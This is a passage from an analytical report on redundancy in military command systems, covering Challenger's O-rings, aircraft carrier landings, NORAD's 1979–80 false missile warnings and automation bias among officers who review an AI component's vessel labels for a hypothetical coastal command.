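Bunn knew of no public data that would show which column is closest to reality. He suggested collecting some from mock attacks in which guards and attackers use harmless weapons. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation cannot supply the missing data. The coastal command could collect its own data by inserting known errors into recorded cases and counting how many get past one, two and three reviewers.

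Sagan's third danger is that people take greater risks because they feel protected. The joints of the Space Shuttle's booster rockets each had two rubber O-ring seals. On the night before Challenger's last launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold could stiffen the first seal. Four senior managers at the manufacturer had favoured a delay, but they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold disabled both. Other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's rules for accepting risk, so overconfidence in the spare seal may be only part of the explanation.

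### The evidence from aircraft carriers

Researchers at Berkeley studied air traffic control, a Californian electricity grid and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers, all of which seemed to contradict Perrow. La Porte and Consolini (1991) argued in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* that all three were far more reliable than existing theory predicted.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how an aircraft carrier prepares for each landing. Four engines below deck control the cables that catch the aircraft, and crews must set each engine for the aircraft's weight. Too high a setting can tear off the tailhook, and too low a setting can let the aircraft roll into the sea. Separate teams in different compartments set the engines by hand, while up to a dozen people listen for mistakes. By April 1987, aircraft had landed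 on the USS Enterprise 250,000 times, which required about a million settings, and there was no record of an aircraft lost to a wrong setting. Experienced crew estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in 20 years.

Rochlin and colleagues credit constant training and overlapping knowledge of one another's jobs for the reliability of aircraft carrier flight operations. They also note that even the lowest-ranking sailors on deck must stop flight operations if they see a danger, and face no penalty for being wrong. This rule directly counters social shirking, in which people neglect a duty because they assume someone else will do it.

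Dulac and colleagues reply that carriers and air traffic control are loosely coupled, so their record supports Perrow. Controllers keep aircraft miles apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. The researchers visited carriers in peacetime, when a carrier can delay or divert a landing. The sailor also has authority only to stop operations, which is nearly always safe on a flight deck, unlike holding fire at the coastal battery. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the units in the original research may not represent the larger organisations around them.

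Comparing carriers' accident rates in peacetime and in combat, when delays are more harmful and coupling is tighter, could help decide between the two views. An unchanged rate would greatly strengthen the high-reliability school's case, while a higher rate with the same crews and training would favour Perrow. Dulac and colleagues looked for statistics to make this comparison and found none. Records of near misses would also help, but the Navy did not document wrong settings that someone corrected in time, so nobody can tell how often the listeners caught an error.

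### The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) collected data from satellites and radars and sent warnings of missile attack to other command posts. On 9 November 1979 its computers reported a mass attack. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), someone had accidentally fed test scenario data into the live system. The warning led to a threat assessment conference, in which senior officers judge whether a threat is real. They did not go on to a missile attack conference, which would have brought in the president.

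The false warnings of 1980 came from a test of the communication lines. To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a blank attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. On 3 June, a faulty chip, which GAO later priced at 46 cents, began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, reconstruct what followed. At about 2.26 a.m., the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty officer sent the crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were false, for three reasons:

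- The satellites and radars, some of which fed the posts directly, had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack.
- Different posts were receiving different numbers.

Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no threat, because the procedure was already under way. Three days later, engineers looking for the fault ran the live system in the same configuration. They reproduced the error, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

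In all three alerts, the false warning came from a test or from equipment used for one. Maintenance caused the failures because it was not separated enough from operations. Independent sensors and trained people caught the 1980 errors. Those people were well practiced, having held 3,703 routine conferences about ambiguous signals in the previous 18 months, or nearly seven a day.

| Weakness in 1979–1980 | What NORAD or Strategic Air Command changed | Equivalent for the coastal command |
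|---|---|---|
| Software tests ran on the live system | A separate test site, for $16 million | A spare set of machines for full exercises |
| Line tests looked like attack warnings | A different format for line tests | Link tests with no field for a target |
| Nothing compared outgoing messages with the original data | Software that traces each message | Units that check the commander's signature |
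| NORAD could not see what others received | A display of outgoing messages, which its commander must release | A console that shows each order as the units received it |
| The bomber duty officer had to alert crews on any warning | Under most conditions, a comparison with the sensors first | A check of each label against raw radar data |

The last change makes a wrongful action less likely, but it uses some of the few minutes bombers would have to escape a real attack. Hart and Goldwater also wondered whether the officers could have recognised a real attack that began amid such stray data.

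They concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, but GAO testified in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". By then GAO had also found that false events were still occurring, and that the system's software was hard to change because its functions were poorly separated.

### The human reviewer as a redundant component

An officer who reviews the fusion component's labels is also a redundant component, and the review catches fewer errors if the two tend to fail together. If the component mislabels 1 vessel in 100 and the officer, working independently, mislabels 5 in 100, both are wrong about 5 vessels in 10,000. But if the officer accepts 60 per cent of the component's errors, 60 in 10,000 get through. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, makes the second outcome more likely.

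*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the best recent military experiment. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point each made ten decisions about whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most decisions, an AI algorithm or a human analyst gave advice that was randomly right or wrong, and the cadet could then change the answer. Some advisers were described as extensively tested and others as still in testing. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, similar to the cadets in age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

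Cadets changed their answers much less often than the public did. Kahn and colleagues report rates of 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public in their summary tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in their text. Going by the figures in the text, cadets changed 8.5 per cent of answers when the adviser was supposedly well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference.

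Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, which training may have helped produce. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent, so they had less reason to change their minds. The statement about testing was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer told that a component has passed its tests may therefore check it less, even when it is wrong.

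People doing their own jobs may resist automation bias better than study volunteers do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result, while the other four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Targeting officers are also experts doing their own work, but an officer who must approve hundreds of targets a day may have as little time for each target as an online worker has for each task.

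Several conditions make an officer's errors follow the machine's:

- **Shared displays.** If the officer sees only the merged picture, a missing contact is missing for both. In 1980, Strategic Air Command could reject NORAD's numbers because it had its own feed from some sensors.
- **Time pressure.** Accepting a label takes a second, while checking it against the radar track may take two minutes.
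- **Good past performance.** Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Suppose a new model errs a tenth as often, but officers now accept 90 per cent of its errors where they used to accept 30. Total errors fall only to about a third.
- **Loss of practice.** Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeated deference may erode officers' ability to make complex assessments themselves. At 200 vessels a day and one error in 1,000, the whole staff would meet a wrong label only once in five days.

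A reviewer can also err by rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew overruled it.

### Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent

The simplest protection is for officers to record their own answer before they see the AI's. All the West Point participants did this, so the experiment shows how much the AI still influenced them but not how much the protection helped. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the cadets about half the time. On that basis, they gave way in roughly 13 to 28 per cent of disagreements, depending on which set of figures is correct. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted 60 to 80 per cent of automated recommendations, even demonstrably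 wrong ones.

The table applies these rates to the coastal command. They come from different tasks and people, so it is only a rough guide.

| Review method | Wrong labels that get through, per 10,000 vessels |
|---|---|
| No review | 100 |
| Officer sees the AI's label first | 60–80 |
| Officer judges first, then may change the answer | 17–32 |
| Officer judges first, and a second officer settles disagreements independently | 5, plus any errors by the second officer |

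The last method would produce about 12 disagreements a day among 200 vessels, which a second officer could settle in under half an hour. The first officer's review would take much longer, nearly seven hours a day if each vessel takes two minutes. The command could limit that review to vessels that the planner wants to act against, plus a random sample of those labelled civilian. Without the sample, the review would never catch a missile craft that the component had mistaken for a fishing boat.

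Having the officer judge first does not help if the officer and the AI both use the same outdated file, as the Minab school strike suggests. The officer should therefore start from the raw radar track and camera image. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs make people verify the AI's output for themselves, and warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

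Officers need time set aside for practice. They could work one shift a week without AI labels, then review recordings that contain planted errors. If an officer misses 12 of the 60 errors, the command can use this measured miss rate of 20 per cent instead of the assumed rates.

### When the three measures conflict

**Isolated machines get their updates late.** The order gateway is safest with no outside connection, but then someone has to carry in each update and may bring in malware with it. Suppose each visit has probability q of introducing malware, and each day without an update raises the daily chance of a break-in by r, because attackers learn of more flaws. With a visit every T days, the average daily risk is about q/T + rT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2q/r). If q is 1 in 1,000 and r is 1 in 100,000, the best interval is about 14 days. For a machine that outsiders can reach, r might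 be 100 times higher, and the best interval would be about a day and a half. These values are invented, but the command can use the formula to set a separate interval for each machine.

**Diverse components take more work to maintain.** Three different models need three sets of updates and tests, and each supplier gives attackers another possible way in. As with command nodes, the extra suppliers help only if each can access only its own component. Testing several fusion components takes less work than testing several planners. Once staff have established what 600 recorded vessels were, a computer can score all three fusion components against the same answers. Plans have no single correct answer to score against, so an officer has to judge each one. The command should therefore diversify the fusion components and keep one main planner, with a simpler standby.

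**Maintainers can undo redundancy.** Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the O-rings off the new oil plugs. A technician who services all three fusion components in one morning can likewise make the same mistake on all of them. The command should have different people service the components on different days, and each component should pass its tests before work starts on the next. Each technician's access should expire when the job ends. An urgent security fix may justify a faster schedule, but one component should still stay untouched until the first has passed its tests.

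**Realistic tests breach the separation between testing and live operations.** The simulated boat used to test the coastal command's monitor enters the live radar data, much as the test scenario entered NORAD's computers in 1979. Testing on separate machines would be safer but would miss faults in the live ones. The command can limit live tests to one simulated boat at a time, with the commander's knowledge, and simulate mass attacks only on the spare machines. The gateway's block on firing at the simulated boat is also a hazard, because a mistake in the list of blocked targets could protect a real attacker. Each entry should therefore cover a single radar track and expire after ten minutes.
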